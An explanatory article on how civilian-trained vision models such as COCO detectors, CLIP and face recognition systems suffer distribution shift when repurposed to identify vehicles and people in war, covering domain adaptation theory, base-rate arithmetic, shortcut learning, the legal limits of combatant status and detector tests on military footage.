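# Distribution shift when civilian-trained vision models are used for battlefield identification

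## What changes when a civilian vision model is used in war

A computer vision model is a program that describes the contents of an image, such as where the cars are, whether there is a person, or whose face it shows. Developers train the model on images labelled with the right answers, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match those answers, rather than writing rules by hand. Most of the large public image collections used for training come from civilian life. Repurposed models are civilian-trained models that armed forces now use, with or without further training, to identify vehicles and people in programmes such as the US military's Project Maven.

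When a civilian vision model is used in war, the images it receives differ from those it was trained on. The vehicles are different, the camera may be a thermal one on a drone, and people are often trying hard not to be seen. This kind of gap between training data and the data in use is called distribution shift. It matters because a model returns its answer in the same format whether or not the image resembles anything in its training data, and because a high score on civilian test images is not enough to show that the model will be accurate on battlefield images.

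### What the models take in and put out

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name ("truck") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, describe detection as both stating that an object of some class is present and locating it. An ordinary detector's list of classes is fixed during training, so an object outside the list gets a wrong name or no box. A person detector has only one class. Many of the detectors discussed later belong to the YOLO series ("You Only Look Once"), single networks that predict all the boxes in one pass and so run fast enough for live video.

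A face recognition system converts a cropped image of a face into a long list of numbers called a feature vector. It is trained to produce similar vectors for photographs of the same person. The system then measures how close two vectors are, usually by the cosine of the angle between them (1 means they point the same way), and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. *Masked Face Recognition Challenge* (2021) describes a training set whose builders discarded pictures of the same person as duplicates when their similarity exceeded 0.95. The system can compare a face with one claimed identity or search a whole gallery of faces. Searching a gallery is much riskier, for arithmetic reasons explained below.

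CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built at OpenAI, works with text as well. It has one network for images and one for text, and both put out vectors in the same space. Training takes a batch of N images with their captions, which gives N × N possible pairings. It pushes up the similarity of the N true pairs and pushes down that of the N² − N false ones. To classify a new image, the user writes down candidate names, say "T-72 tank" and "Leopard 2 tank", and CLIP compares the image with each. If sₖ is the similarity to name k, that name gets the share

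pₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where τ is a number that sets how sharply the shares separate. The shares add up to 1 over whatever names the user happened to write. So a photograph of a tractor, with only tank names on offer, comes back as some tank or other. CLIP also draws no boxes; it labels the whole image. Some newer detectors, YOLO-World among them, borrow CLIP's text network so that a user can ask for boxes by name.

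### Detecting, recognising, identifying

"Identification" covers several tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Detection means finding that a vehicle or person is present. Recognition means determining the type, such as a tank or, more narrowly, a T-72. Identification in the strict sense means determining which vehicle it is, whose it is, or who the person is.

Most published tests don't address the most important question, which side a vehicle belongs to. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) merges tanks, howitzers, cars and buses into one class, "vehicle", so that civilian detectors can be scored on military footage. It acknowledges that a human operator would still have to judge whether the vehicle is a threat. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden,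 Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tests recognition of vehicle types, with 18 classes that separate a T-72 from a T-90 and a Boxer from a Fuchs. Both armies in Ukraine operate T-72s, so even if a model recognised the type perfectly, identifying the side would require something other than the vehicle's shape.

The gap is even wider for people. A person detector gives a rifleman, a medic and a farmer the same label, "person". A face recognition system can name someone only if their photograph is already in the gallery, and a name is not evidence that the person is a fighter.

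### What is in the training images

Most detectors start from COCO ("Common Objects in Context"), a collection of 328,000 photographs, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Its creators, Lin and colleagues, wanted object types "easily recognizable by a 4 year old", and they found candidates partly by asking children aged four to eight to name what was around them. The resulting list of 272 candidates did not include tanks. They cut it to 91 by vote, dropping types for which 5,000 examples would be hard to find, and released 80 of these in 2014. The vehicles among the 80 are bicycle, car, motorcycle, airplane, bus, train, truck and boat.

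COCO's builders sought out cluttered scenes with partly hidden objects because they thought earlier collections were too tidy. But recognizing a howitzer partly covered by a camouflage net is a different problem from recognizing a chair partly hidden behind a dining table.

Larger datasets have more classes, but most are still everyday objects. *Objects365* has 365 categories, more than 600,000 training images and over 10 million boxes. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), its categories are the most frequent of an initial 442 drawn from daily life. That selection rule removes objects civilians rarely photograph. The class list on the *Objects365 Dataset* page from Ultralytics, the company behind several YOLO versions, includes gun, helmet, helicopter and heavy truck, but no armoured vehicle. One exception is Open Images, another large public dataset. Ultralytics lists 601 classes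 for it, including "Tank", "Missile" and "Rifle", though "Tank" isn't divided into types.

Civilian aerial datasets also lack classes for military vehicles. *RT-OVAD* (2024) lists all the classes in xView, a set of overhead images. They include many types of truck, crane and ship, and even the straddle carrier, but no military vehicles. VisDrone, a set of drone images of Chinese cities and suburbs, has ten classes, which cover people and ordinary traffic.

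Radford and colleagues built CLIP's training set by searching the internet for 500,000 terms and collecting 400 million images with accompanying text. The list of terms started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. "Tank" must be one of those words, so CLIP's training very probably included tanks. But most captioned pictures of tanks on the web are likely to be from parades, museums and the press, and van Woerden and colleagues describe the training images as mainly high-quality internet imagery.

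Face datasets consist largely of celebrities, because the web holds many labelled pictures of each. VGGFace has 2.6 million images of 2,622 people from the Internet Movie Database, and only about five percent of the images are in profile, according to *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022). Its successor, VGGFace2, varies more in pose, age and lighting, and its images are all relatively high resolution. *MS-Celeb-1M* (2016) ranked candidates by how often they appear on the web and did not balance them by profession, gender, nationality or age, relying on its size for variety. Microsoft later withdrew that dataset after critics found people in it who were not celebrities, but *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that researchers still search for it and build on it. *WebFace260M* (2022), the largest public set at its release, has 260 million faces of 4 million people from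 more than 200 countries and regions, but they are still people whom a search engine can find by name.

Nobody built these collections to cover thermal cameras, smoke, deliberate camouflage, or the faces of the wounded and the dead.

### Three ways to reuse a model

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. CLIP was one of their first examples. Adapting such a model is attractive because someone else has already paid for the general training, but Bommasani and colleagues warn that every adapted model inherits the flaws of the original.

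The approach that takes the least work is zero-shot use, with no training on the military task. A CLIP user supplies the vehicle names as text, while a user of a COCO detector maps its classes to the military ones. Liezenga and colleagues counted all eight COCO vehicle classes as "vehicle", so a tank that the detector boxed and labelled as a truck or a boat would count as a correct detection.

Another approach is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, using civilian images that resemble military ones in some respect. For example, the publicly available VisDrone dataset contains images taken from drones, in which objects appear small, but it has no images of tanks.

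The most direct way to adapt a civilian model is to fine-tune it on military images. Van Woerden and colleagues collected about 50 public photographs for each of their 18 classes and used 16 per class for training. They compared linear probing, which freezes the image network and trains only a last layer that sorts its vectors into classes, with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every number in the model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how a general model tends to lose earlier abilities as it adapts to a narrow domain, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

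A military version of COCO, the civilian image dataset, would be hard to build. Labelling COCO took more than 70,000 hours of work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and eight workers checked each image just to identify which categories it contained. An army can't send secret drone footage to anonymous workers online, and few of them would know a 2S1 howitzer from a 2S3. Existing military collections tend to stay closed, like the European STORE dataset, which only members of its consortium can use. CLIP can also be adapted faster when an unfamiliar vehicle appears at the front, because it needs only the vehicle's name, while a conventional classifier needs a new set of labelled images.

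### Three kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues classify distribution shifts by which part of the relation between an image x and its correct label y changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(x), changes, while the correct label for any given image, p(y|x), stays the same. A T-72 seen in snow, under netting, or through a thermal sight is still a T-72, though the model may fail to recognize it.

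In prevalence shift (also called label shift), the share of each class, p(y), changes, while the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. Suppose a model flags 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. On a test set of 1,000 vehicles, half of them military, it raises 450 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 98% of its alarms are correct. If the same model is used on a road where the vehicles look the same but only 10 in 1,000 are military, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 20 false ones, so fewer than a third of its alarms are correct.

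In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same appearance calls for a different label. If the label is "enemy" and one side captures a column of the other's tanks, identical pictures now need the opposite label. More images of tanks won't help, because the labels on the old ones are out of date.

Real deployments mix all of these shifts. The most obvious battlefield problem, a vehicle for which the model has no class, does not fit neatly into any of them. It resembles a prevalence shift in which the vehicle's share of the data rises from zero, except that the model cannot output the right answer whatever the image shows.

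### How to read the scores

In a frame with four vehicles, a detector might draw five boxes with these confidence scores: right (0.95), right (0.90), wrong (0.80), right (0.60) and wrong (0.40). The two wrong boxes are false alarms, and the vehicle without a box is a miss. If the operator hides every box below 0.70, this removes one false alarm but also hides a correct detection, so any fixed cut-off trades false alarms against misses.

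Average precision (AP) summarizes performance across all the cut-offs in one number. To calculate it, one goes down the list and, at each newly found vehicle, records the share of boxes so far that are right: 1 of 1, 2 of 2, then 3 of 4. The missed vehicle counts as 0. The average over the four vehicles is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, about 0.69, or an AP of 69. The mean AP over several classes is called mAP. AP is convenient for ranking detectors, but it combines missed tanks and buses flagged as tanks into one score, while commanders and lawyers would treat them as different kinds of error.

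A detector's box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the box a human drew. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the usual standard is at least 0.5. A stricter version, AP@0.5:0.95, averages results over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Liezenga and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. The human's box around a tank includes the gun barrel, while a detector with civilian training tends to box only the hull. If the human's box is 100 pixels wide and the detector's covers 72 of them at the same height, the overlap is 0.72. The detector's box passes five of the ten thresholds. At the other five, it counts as a false alarm and the tank counts as a miss, even though a person watching the screen would say the detector had found the tank.

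The key figure for face recognition is the false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly calls a match. A rate of one in 10,000 may be safe for checking a single claimed identity. But searching for a stranger's face in a watch list of 50,000 people takes 50,000 comparisons, which at that rate produce five false matches on average. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more people who really are on the list.

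A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, about 90 should be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident, and an operator who trusts those boxes will be wrong 40% of the time instead of the expected 10%. Average precision (AP) does not measure this, because it depends on how detections are ranked by confidence, not on the confidence values themselves. A detector can therefore keep its AP under new conditions even if its confidence no longer matches its accuracy.

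### The kinds of evidence

Researchers can prove limits on a model's error in new conditions by making assumptions about how those conditions differ from the training conditions. Even when the proof is correct, the assumptions are hard to check in a war because correct labels arrive late or never.

Controlled tests change one thing at a time, so they can show exactly what caused a drop in performance, which no battlefield recording could. Van Woerden and colleagues covered their photographs with grey bars, streaks and dots, increasing the covered area from none of the image to all of it in steps of 5%. Such tests are less realistic, because grey dots don't reproduce the effect of real snow. If the photographs come from public sources, they may also have been in the training data of models like CLIP.

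Field trials test real sensors on real vehicles in real weather. However, they are short, and the organisers choose the place, the targets and often which results to publish. Reports from wars describe the conditions that matter, including opponents who are actually hiding, but they rarely give the number of correct and incorrect identifications. Much of their information also comes from armies and vendors with a stake in the results. When a strike goes wrong, outsiders can seldom tell whether the model, old intelligence or the operator was at fault.

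## What theory says about error under distribution shift

Theory shows what determines how often a civilian-trained model will mistake a tractor for a tank, and which parts of that error nobody can estimate without labelled images from the battlefield. It can't predict the error rate itself. Some of the most useful results need only arithmetic.

### A ceiling on the error

The best-known theorem is one that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for classifiers with two possible answers, such as "military" and "civilian". They call the setting of the training data the source domain and the setting of use the target domain ("target" here has nothing to do with targeting). For a classifier h from some family of possible classifiers,

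εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d + λ.

Here εₜ(h) is the share of target images that h gets wrong. Ordinary testing measures the source error, εₛ(h), which is the share of source images that h gets wrong.

The divergence, d, measures how different the two sets of images are for classifiers of this family. If two classifiers disagree with each other on 2% of civilian photographs and 40% of thermal drone frames, the gap between those rates is 0.38. Half of d is the largest gap that any pair in the family can produce. Measuring it takes images but no labels. Nobody can check every pair, so Ben-David and colleagues approximate d by training another classifier to tell source images from target images. If that classifier does no better than chance, the estimate of d is small. If it is always right, as it easily might be with Flickr photographs and thermal video, the estimate of ½ d reaches its maximum of 1.

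The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves. It is small when one classifier works well in both settings.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with that lowest combined error. Whenever h is wrong on a target image, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on target images exceeds their rate on source images by at most ½ d, and they disagree on a source image only when at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

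The bound only sets an upper limit on the target error. If a model has a source error of 3% and ½ d is 0.6, the limit is 63% plus λ, so the real error could be 4% or 60%. The value of λ is also unknown, because estimating it takes labelled target images. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of those would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their own experiment, which sorted product reviews into positive and negative, they left λ out as negligible, and the divergence alone still came to well over one half for two of the source domains. More distant domains did give higher error, as the bound suggests. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, call bounds of this type usually vacuous in practice, meaning that the limit is too high to rule anything out.

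Rosenfeld and Garg get a much tighter bound by holding the deployed model fixed and training a critic to agree with it on source images and disagree with it on target images. If even the best critic can't disagree much, the model's error is probably low. Across many image benchmarks, the bound held almost every time, including when accuracy fell by as much as 70%. But it assumes that the true labels disagree with the model on target images no more than the best simple critic does. That seems reasonable when the shift comes from weather or a new camera, but it is harder to accept when someone is trying to make the model fail. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that nobody can bound error under distribution shift without assumptions.

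### Reweighting the images one has

If the shift is purely a covariate shift, there is a way to calculate the target error from source images. It is called importance weighting. Each labelled source image x gets the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x),

which is how many times more common such an image is in the target domain. The weighted average of the model's errors then estimates its error there.

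For example, suppose 90% of the test images are clear and 10% are foggy, and the model errs on 5% of the clear ones and 40% of the foggy ones. Its overall error is 8.5%. At the front, 30% of images are clear and 70% are foggy. Clear images therefore get a weight of 1/3 and foggy ones a weight of 7, and the weighted error is 0.9 × 1/3 × 5% + 0.1 × 7 × 40% = 29.5%. This calculation requires no labeled images from the front. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) gives a looser upper bound that doesn't require knowing which images the model gets wrong. The target error is at most the source error times the largest weight, which here is 7 × 8.5%, or 59.5%.

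The weighted estimate becomes less reliable as the relevant images get rarer. If only ten images in a test set of 1,000 were foggy, those ten would determine almost the whole estimate. If none were, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes both the high variance when the domains overlap weakly and the lack of a usable estimate when they don't overlap.

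No learning method can guarantee, from source data alone, that a model will correctly label kinds of images that occur only in the target data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, proves this by comparing two possible worlds. The worlds agree on every source image but give opposite labels to a kind of image absent from the source data, such as a howitzer under netting in a thermal sight. A learner that has only source data receives the same data in both worlds and so produces the same model, which must be wrong about the new images in at least one of them. The proof rules out only a guarantee. In practice, models often generalize to images unlike any they trained on.

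Even where the domains overlap, importance weights are hard to calculate for photographs, because in principle this requires the joint distribution of all the pixels in both domains. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found this so hard to approximate that its experiment on covariate shift instead varied the ratio of cats to dogs, which is really a prevalence shift. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) also proved, in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, that reweighting can greatly improve learning in one task and badly damage it in another, even when the data available to the learner look the same in both.

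### When military vehicles are rare

The drop in correct alarms on a road with few military vehicles follows a simple formula, which also shows that prevalence shift can do more damage than bad images. Let π be the share of vehicles that are military, c the share of military vehicles the detector catches, and f the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

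πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

Take a detector that catches 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones, and suppose that poor images cut the catch rate to 60% and raise the false flags to 10%. Per 1,000 vehicles, this gives:

| Images | Military share | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 450 | 25 | 94.7% |
| Poor | 50% | 300 | 50 | 85.7% |
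| Good | 2% | 18 | 49 | 26.9% |
| Poor | 2% | 12 | 98 | 10.9% |

On a balanced test set, the poor images lower the detector's performance by nine percentage points. Moving the detector to a road where one vehicle in fifty is military lowers it by 68 points. A laboratory that tests only on balanced sets will therefore focus on image quality and miss the larger drop that occurs when military vehicles are rare.

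If the operator knows π, the share of vehicles that are military, a higher confidence cut-off can reduce the share of alarms that are false. But for nine out of ten alarms to be correct when π is 2%, a detector that still catches 90% of military vehicles could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of civilian ones, instead of 5%. Operators rarely know π in a war, because it can differ between two roads a few kilometres apart and change overnight when a unit moves.

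### Shortcuts and misplaced confidence

Training rewards a model for using any feature that separates the classes, even one unrelated to the object. Suppose tanks stand on mud and cars on asphalt in 95% of the training photographs. A model that learns only to recognize mud is 95% accurate, and mud is easier to learn than the shape of a turret. When tanks drive on roads and cars park in fields, the same rule may be wrong more often than right. Researchers call this shortcut learning, a term that *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) made standard. If every training photograph has the same bias, the data can't reveal the problem.

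MSTAR, the standard public set of radar images for recognizing military vehicles, shows ten vehicle types, and networks score about 99% on it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and trained a network on what remained. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing, because the training and test images share the same background clutter.

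Shaya then tested what happens when the ground changes, using ATRNet-STAR, a newer radar set of 40 civilian vehicle types. A network trained on two simple scenes scored 96.8% on held-out images from those scenes and 22.8% on new, cluttered ones. Networks that received images with everything but the vehicle blanked out scored 30.8% on the new scenes. The background was therefore misleading, but removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 lost points, so most of the drop had some other cause. Radar images look nothing like photographs, so these numbers don't carry over to cameras, even if the mechanism does.

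A model often returns high confidence even when it is failing, and the formula that turns CLIP's similarities into shares shows why. With τ = 0.01, an image whose similarities to "tank" and "truck" are 0.30 and 0.27 gets a 95% share for "tank". An image with similarities of 0.10 and 0.07, which resembles neither, also gets 95%. The formula uses only the difference between the two similarities, so the share measures which name fits better, not whether either fits. A shortcut makes this worse, because a strong background cue can produce a large difference by itself.

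Prevalence shift also makes a model's confidence scores wrong, even if the model was perfectly calibrated on a balanced test set. On that test set, a confidence of 0.9 that a vehicle is military means odds of 9 to 1. On the road where 2% of vehicles are military, those odds have to be multiplied by 2/98, so the probability is about 16%, although the screen still shows 0.9.

This makes it risky to infer a model's accuracy in the field from its own outputs. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), confidence no longer tracks accuracy reliably under shift, and scores based on agreement between predictions can rise while the predictions are consistently wrong. Rosenfeld and Garg compared several methods of estimating accuracy without labels and found that the methods usually overestimated it, and by more as the true accuracy fell. The US Air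 Force test in which a model was about 90% confident and 25% accurate fits this pattern.

### An opponent who adapts

All of these results treat the target domain as fixed. Unlike fog, however, tank crews adapt to what the detector can see. Suppose a detector misses 5% of vehicles in the open and 60% of those under nets. If 10% of vehicles are under nets during the field trial, it misses 10.5% overall. Once crews learn that uncovered vehicles get hit and put 80% of vehicles under nets, it misses 49%, even though the detector and the nets are the same.

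The best estimate of the divergence is out of date as soon as the opponent reacts, and the reaction depends on the model. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) applies the Ben-David bound to cases where people respond to a model and so change the data it receives. In war the response is also hostile, and crews will look for the images on which the model fails, including those with no counterpart in its training data. Most test scores are averages, which are a poor guide to error against such an opponent, so the error under the worst conditions the opponent has the means to create becomes more relevant.

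An opponent can't create the worst case that theory allows at will, because camouflage nets take time to put up and are awkward to move with, and crews usually don't know which model they are facing. The side that owns the model can't collect and label new images instantly either, so accuracy in a long war probably depends a good deal on which side adapts faster.

### Why combatant status is not a visual class

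An image can contain enough information to identify a vehicle's type, but whether a person may lawfully be attacked depends on conduct and law as well as appearance.

The *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) sets out the International Committee of the Red Cross's (ICRC) reading of the law. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants at all times, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Every Casualty Counts' *Civilians participating in hostilities* summarizes the three requirements that a specific act must meet to count as direct participation. The act must be likely to cause military harm, or death or destruction among protected civilians and their property. It must cause that harm directly, in one step, and it must be designed to support one party to the conflict against another.

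The shapes and textures in an image don't establish any of these. A man loading crates onto a pickup may be supplying a mortar team or a grocery shop. A man firing a rifle from a doorway may be attacking soldiers or defending his shop from looters, and only the attack on soldiers has the required link to the conflict.

Suppose drones film men with rifles in two districts, and the footage looks the same in both. In district A, 60% of these men are fighters. In district B, where herders carry rifles against thieves, 20% are. A model trained on footage from A can do no better than always answer "fighter", which misclassifies 40% of the men in A and 80% in B. The divergence between the districts is zero because the images don't differ, so the bound reflects the change only through λ, the lowest combined error a single model can achieve on the two districts. Always answering "fighter" gives a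 combined error of 1.2 and always answering "not a fighter" gives 0.8, so λ is 0.8.

More unlabelled footage from B doesn't help, because it only adds pictures of men with rifles. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for models that return a set of possible labels instead of one. Without assumptions linking the training and target domains, two target domains can have identical images and different labels, so even unlimited unlabelled images can't determine how large the sets need to be. Labelled images from B would help somewhat, by showing that "not a fighter" is the better answer there. Always giving that answer cuts the error to 20% but misses every fighter. The labels still wouldn't separate the fighters from the herders, and to produce them someone would have to establish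 each man's status by other means.

Real footage contains more than a man and a rifle. Uniforms, types of weapon and behaviour over hours of video all carry information, and human soldiers rely on the same cues. At least in a war between two uniformed armies on a front line that civilians have left, a uniform is very strong evidence, and a model that recognized uniforms well would usually classify a person's army membership correctly.

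Where fighters and civilians mix, the cues weaken quickly. Suppose 80% of fighters and 10% of civilian men carry a visible rifle, and 5% of the men in an area are fighters. Then only about 30% of the men with rifles are fighters. Among men who also show a second cue of equal strength, such as visits to a known weapons store, the share rises to about 77%, provided the two cues are independent. Cues are often related, as when a shop guard carries a rifle, stands watch at night and meets other armed men, all as part of his job. Fighters without uniform also have a strong incentive to drop whichever cue the other side relies on.

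American "signature strikes", which selected people by their pattern of behaviour rather than their identity, are the closest historical test. Responsible Statecraft reports that strikes in Pakistan and Yemen sometimes targeted people for being military-aged males who lived in a particular town, and that the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, found in 2015 that the method confused civilian and combatant conduct in certain cultures. This is evidence that watching behaviour for longer doesn't necessarily solve the problem, although humans made those decisions, so it isn't direct evidence about vision models. A model trained on the resulting labels would learn the same confusions.

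Wounded and surrendering soldiers are even harder to identify correctly because the strongest visual cues are misleading. An incapacitated soldier is still in uniform and may be lying next to a rifle, but attacking him is unlawful. The ICRC describes the signs that someone is surrendering, injured or taking part in hostilities as highly contextual and extremely challenging for a machine to recognize, and notes that a person's status can change quickly. Good video may show raised hands, but a soldier can also surrender after the model classifies the frame and before the weapon arrives.

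Some legal scholars think this line of criticism is overdone. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics who call autonomous weapons unlawful because they can't reliably tell targets apart have misunderstood what the principle requires. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2026) argues that AI is likely to make parts of targeting law, including distinction, more objective. That may be right, but a legal argument about what armies must do doesn't add information to an image, and people can also make a rule more "objective" by replacing the question of status with something a camera can measure. A more useful approach for judging vision models is Sari's (2026), which splits the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterizing the target legally and singling out the particular person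 or object. A vision model can contribute to the first and perhaps the last, but however accurate it is at those, the target still has to be characterized legally.

### What broad pretraining changes

The best argument for foundation models is that they narrow covariate shift. The hundreds of millions of varied images used to train such a model probably include snow, smoke, odd angles and some tanks, so fewer battlefield images are entirely new to it. In the bound, broad training can lower the divergence. It can also lower λ if the model's features are good enough for a single simple classifier to work in both settings. Rosenfeld and Garg cite evidence that features of this quality are common even under large shifts, which would explain why adapting a model with a few labelled military images is worth trying.

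*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the training mixture of a foundation model is usually opaque, so nobody can say which conditions it covers, and a model can appear robust because the test resembles its training data. Broad training also doesn't change how common fighters are on a given road, and it can't reveal whether a man with a rifle is a fighter.

Pretraining, even on more data from the right sensor, does not reliably remove shortcuts either. Shaya repeated the test with blanked-out vehicles on SARATR-X, a foundation model that its developers trained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored 79.2% on MSTAR with the vehicle missing, about six points more than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Both scored 99.1% with the vehicle visible, so the standard test did not reveal any difference in how much they relied on the background. This result covers only one model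 and one training recipe, and SARATR-X was trained on far less data than CLIP.

Varied training images help mainly when some of them come close to the conditions of use. In another experiment, Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and changed the angles from which the radar looked down at the vehicles. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. Foundation models are trained on more images, not a fixed number spread more widely, so the experiment may slightly understate the benefit of their training data. Even so, distance from the nearest relevant example still seems a better guide to accuracy than the size of the collection.

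In Shaya's radar experiments, accuracy was 22.4% when no vehicle type had training images from within 45 degrees of the test angle. When most types had images at the test angle, accuracy on the remaining types fell to 9.0%, and the network classified most of their images as the types that did have them. Fine-tuning a detector on civilian drone footage creates a similar imbalance, because the footage shows plenty of trucks from above and no tanks. If the effect carries over from radar to cameras, which no one has shown, that fine-tuning could make the detector more likely to classify a tank as a truck.

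## Tests of civilian-trained detectors on military vehicles and people

In the most direct test of civilian detectors on military footage, Liezenga and colleagues ran eight families of detector on video of tanks, howitzers, cars and people. The best one reached an average precision (AP) of 29.3. Detectors of the same type score above 70 on COCO, the civilian collection they were trained on. Distribution shift may account for only part of this difference, because the military footage would probably be hard for any detector, and the test can't show how hard.

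### Detectors on the STORE footage

The partners in STORE, a European Defence Fund project, filmed at a military site in Fontevraud-l'Abbaye, France, and at a testing facility near Kongsberg, Norway. Liezenga and colleagues used 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with labelled boxes around 5,414 people and 5,269 vehicles. Most of the military vehicles are Soviet designs, such as the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicle and the 2S1 and 2S3 howitzers. Some footage has snow or rain, and trees partly hide some objects. Because outsiders cannot access the videos, no public model can have trained on them, an advantage over tests that use web photographs. But frames from the same video look alike, so the set contains far fewer independent cases than 3,316.

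Six of the detector families were versions of YOLO, from YOLOv5 to YOLO11 plus YOLO-World. The other two, RT-DETR and D-FINE, are fast descendants of the "detection transformer", a design that relates all parts of an image to one another and outputs the whole set of boxes at once. As downloaded, the largest RT-DETR (R101) scored 29.3, and YOLO-World, the best of the YOLO versions, scored 27.1. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

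AP depends on both the share of objects a detector finds and the share of its boxes that are correct, so an AP of 29.3 doesn't mean that the detector found 29% of the objects. A detector would score about 29 if it found 35% of the objects with 84% of its boxes correct at every cut-off, or if it found 60% with only 49% correct. The second would miss fewer objects but give a commander many more false detections.

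The size of an object in the image mattered much more than the choice of model. On the stricter score, AP@0.5:0.95, the best version of each of the eight families scored between 13 and 16. RT-DETR R101 scored 7.7 on small objects (up to 32 × 32 pixels) and 54.9 on large ones (over 96 × 96). No model, fine-tuned or not, scored above 10 on small objects seen from the air.

Part of the problem with small objects is that AP penalizes them more for the same error in box position. If an object is 10 × 10 pixels and the detector's box is two pixels too far right and two too low, the overlap is 64 / 136, or 0.47, just below the lowest threshold. The same error on a 100 × 100 pixel object leaves an overlap of 0.92.

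People who appeared large in the image were the easiest to detect, and every detector scored at least 58 on them as downloaded. YOLOv8 L scored 50.4 on large objects of both classes. If that is the plain mean of the two class scores, as is usual, it scored at most 43 on large vehicles. Distribution shift would produce this pattern, since a soldier close to the camera looks much like the people in COCO, while a howitzer doesn't look much like a truck. But boxes that leave out the gun barrel would also produce it. Such boxes affect the headline figure of 29.3 less, because a box around the hull alone usually meets the 0.5 overlap threshold.

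### Fine-tuning on civilian drone footage

Liezenga and colleagues then trained each detector further on VisDrone, the civilian drone images from China. The table shows AP at 0.5 overlap for some of the detectors before and after this training.

| Detector | Air, before | Air, after | Ground, before | Ground, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 L | 15.4 | 18.5 | 22.6 | 13.1 |
| YOLO11 X | 13.3 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 10.6 |
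| YOLO-World X | 15.8 | 19.2 | 28.3 | 14.6 |
| D-FINE M | 16.9 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| RT-DETR R50 | 17.5 | 27.1 | 26.9 | 18.9 |
| RT-DETR R101 | 18.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 21.9 |

All the detectors improved on the aerial footage and got worse on the ground footage. RT-DETR R50, for example, gained 9.6 points on the aerial footage and lost 8.0 on the ground footage. VisDrone has no tanks, so the gain can't come from learning what military vehicles look like. The detectors must have learned something about the view from above or about small objects. So at least part of their weakness on the aerial footage did not come from the vehicles being military.

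The YOLO models lost the most accuracy. On large objects, YOLO11's stricter score fell from 53.4 to 16.1, while RT-DETR R101's fell from 54.9 to 39.7. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that detection transformers may generalise better, and note that RT-DETR also had more varied training data. D-FINE was trained only on COCO and held up about as well, so the extra data is probably not the whole explanation. The procedure also did not guard against the loss of existing abilities, because Liezenga and colleagues kept the version of each model that scored best on VisDrone's validation images, which were all taken from drones.

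Ground frames make up 80% of the STORE selection, so the overall scores mostly reflect the losses on those frames. RT-DETR R50's overall score fell from 27.1 to 26.7 after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned version would probably have come out ahead on a selection with more drone footage. An army could keep both versions and use the fine-tuned one only for drone cameras.

The pattern is less clearly due to viewpoint, because all the aerial video comes from France and all the ground-level video from Norway. Fine-tuning on imagery of Chinese streets may have made the detectors worse in snow and northern forest rather than at ground level. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge this and would have preferred video from both viewpoints at both sites.

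### Hard images and unfamiliar vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military data is still crucial. They may well be right, but they didn't test any detector trained on military data, so their experiment can't show how much it would help. Such a detector might score 70 on this footage, or it might score 35 because many of the targets are only a few pixels in size and partly hidden by trees.

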